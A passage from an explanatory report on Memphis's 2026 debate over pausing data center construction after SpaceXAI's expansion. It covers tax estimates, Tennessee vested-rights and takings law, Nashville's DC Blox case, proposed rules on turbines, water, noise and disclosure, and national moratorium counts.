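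But the company could also build in Southaven, where it had land and a power plant under construction, and where aldermen approved its next building on September 1. The bargaining value of a pause therefore depended on how much worse Southaven was than Memphis for the next building, and the difference seems to have been small.

The AI Now Institute describes xAI's earlier move across the state line into Mississippi as a response to opposition in Memphis. Opposition may partly explain the move, especially for the turbines, which Mississippi let the company run without permits. Darren Musselwhite, the mayor of Southaven, gave a simpler reason in a blog post quoted in The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). He wrote that once xAI had bought its second Memphis site just north of the line, industrial property in Southaven "became ideal for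 further expansion." The company also kept building in Memphis. Under either explanation, it could expand in Mississippi when that suited it.

The ordinance would also have limited the bargaining. It had no known waiver process, so the council could not have approved one building in exchange for, say, 200 local jobs. To make any deal, the council would have had to amend the pause or adopt rules for everyone. Requiring a special use permit would suit such deals better, because officials could consider each project individually and attach conditions.

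Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed instead that developers who met the state's standards get faster permits, tax incentives and help from state agencies. The state House approved the standards 134 to 68 in June, but the Senate did not act. A similar offer might have appealed to SpaceXAI, which has consistently put speed first. But Memphis was already approving the company's buildings quickly and asking for nothing in return, so the city would have had to slow its ordinary process before it could offer a faster one.

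A pause would have put the most pressure on developers that needed a connection from MLGW and had no site across the state line, but these companies had not caused the dispute. The Chamber's warning was also most relevant to them, because a company that has not yet built anything can still choose another city.

### What a year's delay would cost

Lomax warned that a moratorium would stop "new construction jobs and increases in the tax base." The pause would not have reduced the taxes SpaceXAI already paid. Smart City Memphis put those taxes at more than $25 million, which may include county taxes, and said the money had muted criticism of the company inside city government. The city's own share from Colossus 1 was probably about $13 million in fiscal year 2026.

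That allows a rough estimate of the cost of delaying a new project that would pay the city as much as Colossus 1 did.

| What happens to the project | City property tax lost |
|---|---|
| It would not have started during the pause anyway | None |
| It has to wait nine months for power, and the pause adds three | About $3 million |
| The pause delays it by a full year | About $13 million |
| It goes to another state for good | About $13 million in the first year, and more in later years |

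A building with newer and more expensive chips could bring in much more than $13 million in tax. But computer equipment loses taxable value as it ages, so the annual loss from a project that left for good would probably shrink. If the project was SpaceXAI's, a quarter of the lost tax would have gone to the neighborhoods.

Few projects seem to have been close enough to construction to lose a full year. Other companies' large data centers were still waiting for approval to connect to the grid, and SpaceXAI's next two sites were in Southaven, Mississippi. A one-year pause would therefore probably have cost between nothing and perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars, unless it caused a major project to leave Memphis. Losing a major project was the serious risk, but nobody seems to have named a developer that was threatening to leave.

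The construction work is harder to estimate. Nobody seems to have given a figure for the jobs at stake during the August debate, and Smart City Memphis complained that Young had praised the "economic opportunity" of data centers without giving job or salary numbers. A delay would postpone most of this work rather than eliminate it, though workers who need a job this year may not be able to wait. SpaceXAI was also still building in Southaven, within easy commuting distance of Memphis.

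### The mayor, the company, the unions and the undecided

Mayor Young does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium in August. In 2025 he firmly defended xAI, describing its project in *Mayor Young on xAI* (Young, 2025) as a chance to build "something better for communities that have waited far too long." By August 13, 2026, about when the moratorium first appeared on the council's agenda, he was calling for new rules. Since he wanted both growth and rules, he could have supported or opposed the moratorium.

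SpaceXAI seems to have said nothing publicly about the ordinance that month. The Chamber's opposition matched the company's likely interests, but there is no public evidence that the Chamber, a separate organization, was speaking for SpaceXAI.

No Memphis building trades union appears to have taken a public position either. Nationally, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction and to support strong labor standards instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. Electricians get a lot of work from data centers, so a Memphis local would probably have opposed a pause too. Other unions disagreed. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called the unchecked growth of AI data centers a public health crisis.

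The council's vote on August 18 was unanimous, but members had some differences over the pause. Warren voted yes and said two weeks later, "We don't want to be a data center desert." Spinosa also voted yes, then proposed rules that would let construction continue. Hardiman reported that by September 1 some people at City Hall were openly pushing back against the pause. Most members who were not sponsors do not seem to have explained their August votes.

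Voting yes on the first reading was politically easy. Smart City Memphis noted that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area. Among the pause's supporters, Justin Pearson was running for Congress and Jerri Green for governor, and the site named both, along with Smiley, as possible candidates for mayor in 2027. The politics may help explain why nobody voted no, but they don't make the supporters' arguments wrong.

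Janika White was the only member reported to have raised doubts before voting yes on August 18. She asked whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits. The data center developer DC Blox had already sued Nashville over its pause. Even if Memphis won such a case, it would have to pay for its defense, and none of the estimates of lost tax revenue include that cost.

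## Whether the city could lawfully pause building

Janika White asked in August whether a moratorium could get Memphis sued. The answer depended on how far a project had progressed. The city could probably have refused new applications for a year. Its legal position was weaker for applications that developers had already filed, because since 2014 the Tennessee legislature has passed several laws that protect builders from changes in local rules. The city could have done little to stop a building that already had its permit, as Minihard presumably did.

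### The power to pause

Tennessee cities get their zoning power from the state. The main grant, the Tennessee General Assembly's *§ 13-7-201. Grant of power* (2018), lets the legislative body of any municipality regulate the location, size and use of buildings for the public's health, safety and welfare. Whether that includes temporarily stopping permits is a matter of interpretation.

Courts in other states have often found that the general power a city receives from a zoning statute or home rule charter includes the authority to pause building, according to *Land Use Moratoria*, a chapter of a legal reference work. They typically uphold a pause that gives a city time to prepare or amend its zoning ordinance. The Memphis sponsors said they wanted a pause for this purpose.

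Tennessee's legislature seems to have assumed that cities can pause building. Under state law, certain deadlines for builders stop running if a city "enacts a moratorium on development or construction," according to *Development Moratorium*, from the Municipal Technical Advisory Service, a University of Tennessee agency that advises city governments. The provision would make little sense if cities couldn't enact moratoriums, but it sets no limit on how long one can last.

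One Tennessee ruling helps cities a little. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee (2010) upheld the dismissal of a golf course company's suit, which claimed that a city's failure to act promptly on a rezoning was an unconstitutional moratorium. The ruling gives less support for pausing by-right construction, because a builder whose plans meet the code is normally entitled to a permit, while a landowner has no right to a rezoning.

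The pause also had to be a general law. McCormick, Torbett and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance with Public Chapter 1044*, trace this requirement to McCallen v. City of Memphis (1990). Courts give a council wide latitude when it rezones land or changes the zoning text. But when officials, including council members, rule on one site plan or building permit, they are applying existing rules and must rely on evidence, not on fears or politics. So the council could not lawfully have told staff to reject SpaceXAI's next permit because residents objected.

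### Hearings, deadlines and the county

An ordinance that suspends a use the code allows looks a lot like a zoning change. According to the Sycamore Institute, a Tennessee research group, state law requires any community with zoning to follow a standardized planning process. In Memphis, that process includes hearings before both the Land Use Control Board and the council.

The council voted on the moratorium's first reading within days of putting it on an agenda, and news reports mention no board hearing before that vote. The council still had weeks to hold hearings. If it had skipped them, a developer could have asked a court to void the pause on procedural grounds, without proving any right to build. The city's best reply would have been that a moratorium does not change the text of the code.

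Another state law, Public Chapter 1044, would have complicated the pause partway through. From January 1, 2027, it requires local staff to comment on a site plan within 30 business days and, within 60, to approve it or put it on the agenda of a body that can decide. If they miss a deadline, the plan is automatically approved as submitted, which could happen if a city left site plans unreviewed during a moratorium.

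Under the proposed ordinance, Memphis would have refused applications, which might have kept the state deadline from starting to run. A developer could have argued that a city ordinance can't suspend a state deadline. But the law that sets the deadline does not apply to building permits, so Memphis could have approved a site plan and still withheld the building permit.

Memphis could probably have paused approvals without Shelby County, though only inside the city limits. The state gives zoning power to each municipality's own legislative body. A joint city-county division would have carried out the pause, but its staff could have used addresses to separate city applications from the rest.

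Permanent rules are harder for Memphis to adopt alone. The city and county both passed the shared code in 2010, so both would presumably have to approve changes that apply in both places. If the county commission refused, Memphis might have to keep a separate version of the rules for the city. The joint ordinance Sarah Houston requested would have avoided that, and would also have prevented developers from escaping the rules by moving just past the city line.

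### When a builder's rights begin

A vested right lets a builder finish a project under the rules in force when the right began. Tennessee builders used to get this right only after they had a permit and had done substantial construction or spent substantial money. *Vested Property Rights* (2025) describes a 2012 case against the town of Nolensville in which the Court of Appeals held that this was the rule. The developer wanted to build the seventh phase of a project to the road standards of 2003, when the town approved the overall plan, but the court required the 2007 standards.

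According to the Mercatus Center's *How to Streamline Housing Permitting in Tennessee*, opponents of a project used to quickly introduce a zoning bill that would make it illegal, and the city often passed the bill before the builder had got far. The Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 largely ended this practice by locking in the local rules once a city had approved a plan or issued a permit.

Two later laws limited cities further. Until 2023, the "pending ordinance doctrine" let cities judge a permit application under a zoning change that the council had proposed but not yet passed. Owen (2023), in *It's Time to Ban Pending Ordinance Doctrine*, explained that the doctrine was meant to stop developers from rushing to get permits under the old rules, but objected that it let cities enforce laws nobody had voted for. In one of the two laws, *§ 29-43-101 — Legislative intent* (2023), the Tennessee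 General Assembly rejected the doctrine and declared that owners should expect a permit application to be "judged on the law in effect at the time of application."

Then the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 1313* (2025) moved the start of the vested right from approval to submission. MTAS's *Vesting Rights and Periods* gives the current limits:

| Stage of the project | How long the old rules apply | What the builder has to do |
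|---|---|---|
| Building permit, where no development plan is required | 3 years from application | Finish within the time the permit allows |
| Development plan | 3 years from application | Get final approval and permits, and start preparing the site |
| Development plan, after those steps | 5 years in total | Start construction |
| Development plan, after construction starts | Up to 10 years in total | Keep the permits current |
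| Project in several phases | Up to 15 years in total | Keep the permits current |

The clock stops during a moratorium. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 773* (2025), it also stops during a lawsuit over the permit.

An application must "substantially comply" with local rules to earn this protection, and each local government is supposed to define what that means. *Defining "Substantial Compliance" for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413* (O'Hara, 2025) offers cities a sample definition that requires complete, accurate documents. If a city has no definition, rights vest as soon as the developer submits a plan, so the city may have to honor even a very rough plan.

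### What the law protected in Memphis

Minihard was safe from a pause under almost any version of these rules. Even under the old court rule, its permit and hundreds of millions of dollars of construction would have been enough to protect it.

The law lets a city apply new standards to a vested project in a few situations. One is a serious threat to public health or safety that the builder can't fix within a reasonable time, according to MTAS's *Development Standards Enforcement*. The city has to find in writing that the specific project poses such a threat. That finding would have been hard to make about Minihard, because the turbines that worried residents most were in Mississippi.

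Owning land gives a builder no vested right, so SpaceXAI's purchase on Tulane Road did not protect any building it had not yet applied for. Asking MLGW for a power connection did not protect a developer either, because such a request is neither a development plan nor a building permit. If SpaceXAI had submitted a phased plan that showed later buildings on Tulane Road, the old rules could have covered all of them for up to 15 years, but nobody has reported such a plan.

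Applications filed between the first vote in August and the last in October are the difficult case. The pending ordinance doctrine might have allowed staff to refuse them. Without that doctrine, a developer who filed a complete application in September could expect the old rules to apply, but the Memphis ordinance would have stopped staff from processing the application.

The city could have argued that it was only delaying the decision. The legislature stopped the vesting clock during moratoriums, presumably because it expected them to hold up some projects with vested rights. On that reading, Memphis could have made the September applicant wait but could not have applied its new data center rules afterward. A developer would have answered that the right to have an application judged under the old rules means little if the city refuses to judge it. The developer would have had a reasonable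 case, and this part of the ordinance was probably the most likely to lose in court.

### Whether the city would have to pay

A landowner without a vested right can still seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. The main ruling on temporary pauses is the US Supreme Court's Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002).

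The agency, which oversees land use around Lake Tahoe, stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive lots for 32 months in the early 1980s while it wrote a regional plan. Owners who had bought lots to build houses sued. They relied on Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council, a 1992 ruling that a regulation generally requires compensation if it removes all economic use of land, and argued that the moratorium had done so for 32 months.

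The Court ruled against them, 6 to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court has to consider the property as a whole, including its future, and can't treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the government took. Land recovers its value when a temporary building ban ends. Stevens also warned that an automatic duty to pay could apply to ordinary permit delays and push officials to rush their plans. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a government could avoid paying by calling its ban temporary.

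Owners can still win under a more flexible test from Penn Central (1978). A court weighs how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," though some longer ones would be reasonable.

The one-year pause proposed in Memphis did well by this standard. Owners of industrial sites could still have built warehouses or factories, while many of the Tahoe owners could build nothing. Investors know that zoning can change, though a company could argue that it bought industrial land expecting to build a data center by right. Extending the pause past a year would have been riskier.

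If a court had found the pause to be a temporary taking, the city might also have owed less than the project's size suggests. Courts often base compensation on the property's fair rent rather than on what the owner hoped to earn there. A 400 MW data center might earn more than $4 billion in a year, but a year's rent on a vacant industrial parcel would be a tiny fraction of that.

Developers are challenging data center moratoriums in court elsewhere. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a federal suit seeking $100 million from Hill County, Texas, over its moratorium. Texas counties generally lack the zoning power that Tennessee gives its cities, so Hill County may be easier to beat in court than Memphis would have been.

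### The council attorney's doubts

On September 1, Hardiman described a growing fight at City Hall over the pause. By then the council's longtime attorney, Allan Wade, had openly questioned whether the pause was legal. Wade had good reason for doubt under the 2023 and 2025 laws, at least about applications already on file.

Wade was more encouraging about the purpose of the pause. He told a committee that it would give the council time to develop rules, and that Philip Spinosa's framework could help the city do so in less than a year, the Memphis Flyer reported. But he warned that a moratorium could not continue indefinitely.

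That warning matches the reason courts allow moratoriums, which is to give a city time to plan. A city that stops construction for this reason has to do the planning. If Memphis had passed the pause and then done no planning, it would have weakened its legal defense, and a renewal would have been even harder to defend.

### DC Blox and the Nashville Zoo

Nashville had already faced most of these problems over one proposed data center. DC Blox, an Atlanta developer, wanted to demolish two office buildings beside the Nashville Zoo and build a 69,220-square-foot data center, according to CoStar News' *Nashville Zoo opposes building a data center next door to animals* (2026). The data center would have had less than a quarter of Minihard's floor space, but WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, put its cost at more than $700 million.

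The Nashville Zoo worried about the effects on its animals, and a petition against the project gathered more than 500,000 signatures, Techstrong.it reported. DC Blox replied that the site already had a small data center, according to Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up* (2026).

Nashville's zoning code had no category for data centers, so zoning administrator Joey Hargis had to fit the project into an existing one. After early discussions in March, he classified it as an office. On July 17, after receiving floor plans, he reclassified it as a warehouse because the building would mostly store computers. The old zoning allowed both uses. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) describes these decisions and reports that DC Blox bought the land in July for $23 million.

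The city tried several ways to stop the project. Council member Courtney Johnston appealed the zoning decision and proposed a pause. On July 21 the council unanimously halted data center permits until December 1 and passed permanent rules at the same meeting, the Nashville Scene reported. Those rules prohibit a data center on the zoo site. Mayor Freddie O'Connell issued an executive order restricting large data centers, and the city prepared to take the land by eminent domain, which would require the city to pay for it.

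DC Blox sued in federal court on August 11 and called the pause a "targeted attack." The company claimed that the city had violated its right to equal protection by singling out its project, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). It also claimed that it had vested rights under Tennessee law. According to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*, the company alleged in its complaint that the city changed the rules after it had the permits it needed.

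In early October, about two weeks before the final vote in Memphis, a judge refused to block Nashville's measures while the case continued and dismissed much of the suit. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, one reason was that the complaint was inconsistent about which property interest DC Blox claimed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could refile.

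It is unclear how much of the case survived. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reported that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to restate them. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, wrote that the court had "largely dismissed" the suit. Either way, the ruling mostly concerned a badly drafted complaint and did not establish that data center moratoriums are legal in Tennessee.

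The vested rights question went to Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals on December 3. Hargis liked the new rules but thought state law barred him from applying them to an application that predated them. "You can't change the rules midstream," he told the board. Johnston had mocked that reading, saying that under it a developer could draw a snowman, call it a site plan and have vested rights.

Bill Herbert, a former zoning administrator who represented the zoo, pointed out that the city had rejected a DC Blox site plan in June and that the company had no building permit. DC Blox's lawyer, Doug Sloan, responded that the company was "vested in a use," not in a permit. The board sided with the zoo, although its chair, Ross Pepper, called the state law "weirdly written," according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026).

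Pepper had a point. Under the 2025 law, the vesting period begins when a builder submits a permit application, but MTAS's guidance still ties the right to a permit that the city has "issued." A zoning board can't settle the question for the whole state, and its decision doesn't bind Memphis. DC Blox can appeal to the county's chancery court, whose ruling would be more informative.

Right after the hearing, the company had not decided whether to appeal. The Nashville Focal's *DC BLOX Faces Federal Court Deadline as Nashville's Eminent Domain Threat Looms* (2026) reported soon afterward that the company was still weighing its next steps and faced a deadline in the federal case. The city could still try to take the land.

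SpaceXAI would have had a weaker claim than DC Blox that a pause singled it out. Smiley said that Musk's fourth data center had prompted the Memphis proposal, and a lawyer would have quoted that in court. But the ordinance covered every developer and would probably not have stopped Minihard. In DC Blox's case, the city was trying to prevent a particular building. A Memphis developer with a complete application on file when the pause began would have been closer to DC Blox's position.

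### What the state legislature could change

The state grants zoning power, so it can take some of that power back. In August, state senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, announced plans for a bill that would guarantee local governments the authority to approve or reject data centers. The Memphis Flyer reported that the announcement came amid concerns that the legislature might restrict local regulation.

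The concern was reasonable because the vesting laws of 2014, 2023 and 2025 and the new review deadlines all limit local governments. In The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Lawmakers to Weigh Data Center Rules as Local Governments Push Back* (2026), attorney David Raybin called Tennessee "very pro-business" and local governments "ill equipped" to deal with data centers. The state's AI Advisory Council expected to publish an action plan by the end of 2026, but its chair, Jim Bryson, said the council did not expect to recommend legislation.

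By early December, lawmakers had filed at least two data center bills for the session that opens on January 12, 2027. House Bill 24, from Representative Justin Jones, would bar large data centers from farmland. It had no Senate companion when Jones filed it on November 30, according to The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Rep. Justin Jones Files Bill to Ban Data Centers on Farmland* (2026). House Bill 27, from Representative Aftyn Behn, would freeze new data center tax breaks for three years while the state calculates what existing breaks cost, according to Electric 94.9's *2 new bills filed in TN takes aim at data centers* (2026).

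Both sponsors are Nashville Democrats, and Republicans have long controlled the legislature, so neither bill will pass without Republican votes. As described, neither bill would settle whether a city can pause construction. HB 27 would have little effect on a company like xAI, which requested no tax incentives when it came to Memphis.

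## The permanent rules proposed in September and the council's decision

The sponsors of the one-year pause wanted the city to add data center rules to the Unified Development Code by the time the pause ended. The city would have needed to define a data center, add it to the code's table of uses, decide who approves each project, and list the conditions builders must meet. In August, council members said the pause was a way to regulate expansion on the city's own terms and was not "anti-business", according to the Memphis Flyer. Critics such as Kelly Lomax thought the city could protect residents without stopping construction.

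Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren presented the first two plans for permanent rules on September 1. The council could have adopted their plans during a pause or instead of one.

### The committee meeting and the second reading

The two members spoke to the council's Planning and Zoning committee. Hardiman described their plans as part of an effort to find middle ground and reported that other members tried to delay them with procedural maneuvers. The full council passed the moratorium on second reading the same day, leaving one more vote.

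Supporters of the pause had reason to be wary of the new plans, because a quick and weak set of rules could have ended the pause early. Council attorney Allan Wade pointed out that the city would not need a moratorium once it had rules. But if the council had worked only on the pause, it would have begun the one-year period without any draft rules.

Spinosa compared the data center boom to the space race and said Memphis should take part in a "new deal" that also benefited the people it had hurt. He argued that the city could let companies in without accepting their terms. He called his framework "a first step" and wanted the city, the county, TVA, MLGW and residents to work out the details together.

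### Turning principles into rules

According to the Memphis Flyer, Spinosa's framework had five parts, covering environmental compliance, infrastructure costs, the aquifer, the protection of residents, and the local economy, including permanent jobs. Warren's narrower, more specific plan called for public disclosure, penalties and enforcement, and would have banned some kinds of cooling.

The city would have to turn a principle like "aquifer and water security" into a number, a required document or a ban before a permit reviewer could check a set of drawings against it. Three other cities in the region had already written more detailed rules, at least in draft. The table draws on Daily Memphian's *It could soon be more difficult to build data centers in Olive Branch*, City of Little Rock's *Mayor Scott Proposes Stronger Regulations on Data Centers* and Yellowhammer News' *Birmingham adopts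 strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*.

| City | Status | Noise | Cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive Branch, Mississippi | July draft | Separate daytime and nighttime limits | Limits on use, with required reporting |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | Mayor's proposal | In industrial areas, 70 decibels by day and 65 at night | No on-site wells as the primary source; a report on daily use before approval |
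| Birmingham, Alabama | Adopted ordinance, for the largest data centers | Studies before and after construction | Closed-loop systems |

In Memphis, the state's vesting laws would have limited rules like these mainly to new projects.

### Environmental compliance

Companies already have to obey environmental law, so a city rule requiring compliance adds something only if it lets the city check before a data center opens. For example, Memphis could refuse to let a company occupy a building until the company showed an air permit for every generator on the site.

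That rule might have failed at Colossus 1. The health department did not require permits for temporary turbines, so xAI could have said it complied even with 35 of them on the property.

Birmingham's approach is more direct. Its largest data centers must meet 20 conditions to get permits, and one restricts some forms of on-site power generation. Memphis could similarly prohibit a data center from running on portable turbines, whether or not the health department thought the turbines needed permits. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer asked the council on September 1 to regulate turbines, which neither plan seems to have mentioned by name. Even a complete ban in Memphis would not have applied to the turbines in Southaven.

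### Who pays for grid upgrades

A utility may need a new substation or power line to connect a very large customer. If it adds the cost to everyone's rates, households pay part of it, and they keep paying if the customer leaves. Suppose MLGW spent $60 million on a substation and planned to recover the money over 30 years. If the data center closed after three years, other customers would have to cover the remaining $54 million, plus interest.

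Spinosa's framework called for protecting ratepayers from such costs. The usual ways are to make the developer pay for the equipment in advance or sign a long contract with a minimum monthly bill. TVA had already created a higher rate and a capacity charge for data centers in August, so the main costs left for Memphis to deal with were local ones, such as substations and water mains.

Charging developers for grid upgrades also gives them more reason to generate their own power. Without a limit on turbines, a rule that protected people's electricity bills could have worsened the air near data centers.

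### Water and Warren's cooling ban

Warren's proposed ban targeted heavy withdrawals from local sources and cooling systems that evaporate "large amounts of water." In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. Removing one megawatt of heat this way takes about 9,400 gallons a day. A 400 MW building like Minihard would lose about 3.8 million gallons a day if it relied entirely on evaporation, roughly the amount xAI has requested for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together.

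A builder could instead circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans, as a car radiator does. This uses very little water after the first fill but more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when the grid is already under strain. Warren's ban would probably have protected the aquifer but increased demand for power.

The exact wording would matter because some cooling systems that companies call "closed-loop" have sealed pipes around the servers but still release the heat through an evaporative tower outside. A ban on evaporative cooling would cover such a system, but a requirement for closed-loop cooling might not.

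The rule would also need a number for "large amounts," and the council would have to decide whether a project had to break both parts of the rule or just one. If evaporation alone broke the rule, the ban could have ruled out cooling with treated wastewater, which the city had wanted xAI to use at Colossus 1. That would have been a mistake, because using treated wastewater leaves more water in the aquifer.

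Spinosa's framework also covered the aquifer, but less specifically. Little Rock's proposed restriction on wells would not be enough in Memphis, because data centers that buy drinking water from MLGW use the same aquifer. A limit on total drinking water use would work better, but the city would also have to keep the extra pumping away from gaps in the clay above the aquifer.

### Disclosure and penalties

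Warren said people did not want data centers "coming in where we can't say how they're using our resources." A disclosure rule might require developers to state their expected power and water use in their applications and report their actual use every year. If applications had also needed to name the power source, the council would have known that a new building in Memphis was going to run on turbines in Mississippi.

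Warren wanted the rules to cover future expansions too. This could have closed a gap in the moratorium, but only if the city defined an expansion by its power or water use, since Colossus 1 more than doubled its demand without getting a larger building.

The penalties would need to be large to have much effect. A revenue estimate cited by Scientific American implies that a 400 MW data center earns at least $11 million a day. A fine of $25,000 a day, the maximum that Mississippi sought over the company's earthmoving in Southaven, would be less than 0.25% of that. The power to keep a building closed until its owner fixed a violation would be a much stronger deterrent to a company in a hurry.

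### Noise and jobs

Spinosa's piece on protecting residents would presumably have covered noise. Little Rock's proposal would require large data centers to install a sound monitor that records continuously, and the city could ask for the data. Continuous monitoring is better than sending an inspector after a complaint, because the noise may have changed by the time the inspector arrives.

Little Rock's proposal would limit daytime noise in commercial areas to 65 decibels, about as loud as a normal conversation, and would allow the same level all night in industrial areas. Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. But low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily and is a large part of the problem at the Southaven power plant, so a Memphis rule would need a separate limit for it.

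The jobs part is the hardest to turn into a building rule. Data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. Southaven's mayor expected just over 100 jobs from an expansion that includes an 810,000-square-foot building. So a requirement to use local contractors would probably bring Memphis more work than a quota for permanent staff, but most of that work would end when the building opened.

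Neither plan, as the Flyer describes it, included a hearing or council vote on each new data center. This was a serious omission, because Smiley had proposed the pause after learning about Minihard from social media. Under Warren's disclosure rule, the council might have learned about the next project, but members would still have had no say in whether it went ahead.

### Objections from residents and council members

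Yolanda Cooper-Sutton objected that the proposals did nothing about companies placing data centers in Black communities. She and Shelby County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon were working on another framework, but Cooper-Sutton said the council had told her she couldn't move forward with it.

Cooper-Sutton was right that rules on water, noise and cost don't determine which neighborhood gets the next building. A minimum distance between large data centers would help with that. If Memphis had required even half a mile, SpaceXAI could not have put Minihard next to Colossus 2. The city could also have considered the pollution already in a neighborhood before approving anything more. Neither rule would need to mention race, and mentioning it would invite a constitutional challenge.

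Amber Sherman called the committee meeting a "mess." She said the council was trying to please businesses and donors, and asked why its members, "especially the white ones," so often disregarded what the community wanted. Spinosa's proposed framework had not replaced the moratorium, which passed its second reading that day. Sherman had a good point about timing, though, because a framework would not stop any construction while the council worked out the details.

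The dispute became more heated in early October, when a meeting led to protests, calls to police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026).

Houston was more positive on September 1, praising the council for advancing the moratorium and saying the extra time would help the city "get these guardrails right." The ban she requested on nondisclosure agreements by city officials would not fit in a zoning code, but the council could pass it as a separate ordinance. It would stop MLGW officials from promising to keep a project secret, as they did before Colossus 1. It probably would not apply to the Greater Memphis Chamber, a private organization, so a company could still negotiate in secret with the Chamber and bring in the city only at the end.

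The county commission took up a separate pause instead of the joint city-county ordinance that Houston wanted. In October it advanced a moratorium of up to a year for the unincorporated parts of the county, according to Daily Memphian's *County Commission advances data center pause*. The two pauses could keep developers from moving just outside the city, but only while both were in force.

### How Olive Branch wrote rules without a pause

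Olive Branch shows that a city can regulate data centers quickly without a moratorium. On June 9, 2026, its Planning Commission rejected plans for the nearly 600-acre DeSoto Innovation District. Daily Memphian's *Olive Branch Planning Commission denies new project* (2026) reports that the project documents listed a data center as a possible use, which caused an uproar on social media.

City staff had already drafted rules in June. The draft allowed data centers only in industrial districts and only as a conditional use, meaning officials consider each project and can attach conditions. Developers would have had to use closed-loop or recycled water cooling, study the effect on the power grid, and notify property owners within 1,000 feet, according to Hoodline's *Data center showdown as Olive Branch floats DeSoto Innovation District* (2026).

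The July draft added minimum distances that increased with a data center's size. A building of more than 250,000 square feet had to be at least 2,000 feet from public facilities and from single-family homes on land zoned agricultural-residential. Birmingham requires 500 feet from residential districts. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine would be about 12 decibels quieter at 2,000 feet than at 500 and would sound less than half as loud.

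A 2,000-foot buffer around a single point covers almost 290 acres, while Minihard's parcel is 79 acres, so a similar rule could have made many Memphis sites unusable. It still would not have kept Colossus 1 away from most of Boxtown, which is about a mile from the factory.

Floor area is also a poor measure of a data center's effects. A 240,000-square-foot building that used as much power per square foot as Minihard would draw about 300 MW but avoid the largest buffer. A threshold based on megawatts would prevent this.

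Olive Branch adopted its final ordinance on August 18, the day of the first moratorium vote in Memphis. Fleming (2026) reported in *Olive Branch restricts data centers* that the ordinance limits noise and how close data centers can be to homes. The city took only ten weeks from the June meeting and did not stop approvals in the meantime. As late as December, no city in DeSoto County had adopted a moratorium, according to Daily Memphian's *Horn Lake tables vote on data center moratorium*.

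Olive Branch's example supports critics who said Memphis could write rules without a pause. But Olive Branch acted before SpaceXAI had built there, and it did not share its code with a county. In Memphis, the company could have used those ten weeks to file another application, which would probably have fallen under the old rules. A short pause would have prevented that, but Olive Branch's speed makes it harder to justify a full-year pause to write rules on noise and distance.

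### The October decision

On October 20, the longer pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives the length of the failed pause as one year, but Gainor and Reiss and the West Kentucky Star both give 18 months. Eighteen months is probably correct, because one year was the original length and reporters could easily have repeated that figure after the council changed it.

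The short pause ends on March 4, 2027, counting from the vote. By November, council members and city planners had begun putting rules in writing, according to the Daily Memphian's *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing*. The council does not appear to have adopted any by early December.

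## How Memphis compares with other places that paused data centers in 2026

Several hundred American cities, towns and counties had paused data centers by the time the Memphis council voted in August. Many of them, like Memphis, had zoning codes with no rules for data centers, but few had an operator as large as SpaceXAI already running inside their limits.

### How many places have paused data centers

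Nobody keeps an official count of data center pauses, and the unofficial counts published between July and October 2026 range from 54 to 632. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local pauses in a July 29 report, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities, an association of local governments, found at least 76 attempts, most of them successful, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Both counts are probably far too low, because a Georgia Tech tracker that Route Fifty also cites lists almost 40 pauses in Georgia alone.

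*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the highest count, 632 jurisdictions by September 10. The count comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors the meeting records of more than 9,000 cities and counties. Meeting records can reveal pauses that no newspaper covered, but a count based on them may also include pauses that a council discussed but never adopted.

The working paper *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) has the best-documented count of pauses, listing 222 in 30 states as of April. Bommarito used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, minutes and news articles. About 15 of the pauses don't cover data centers, and most of those target cryptocurrency mining. The project's website (*Moratorium Nation*, 2026) marks another 24 as pending or proposed. That leaves roughly 185 data center pauses that governments had adopted by April.

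The pace then increased sharply. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites newer data from Bommarito showing 173 new pauses in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. Adding only June's pauses to the April figure gives more than 350 by August.

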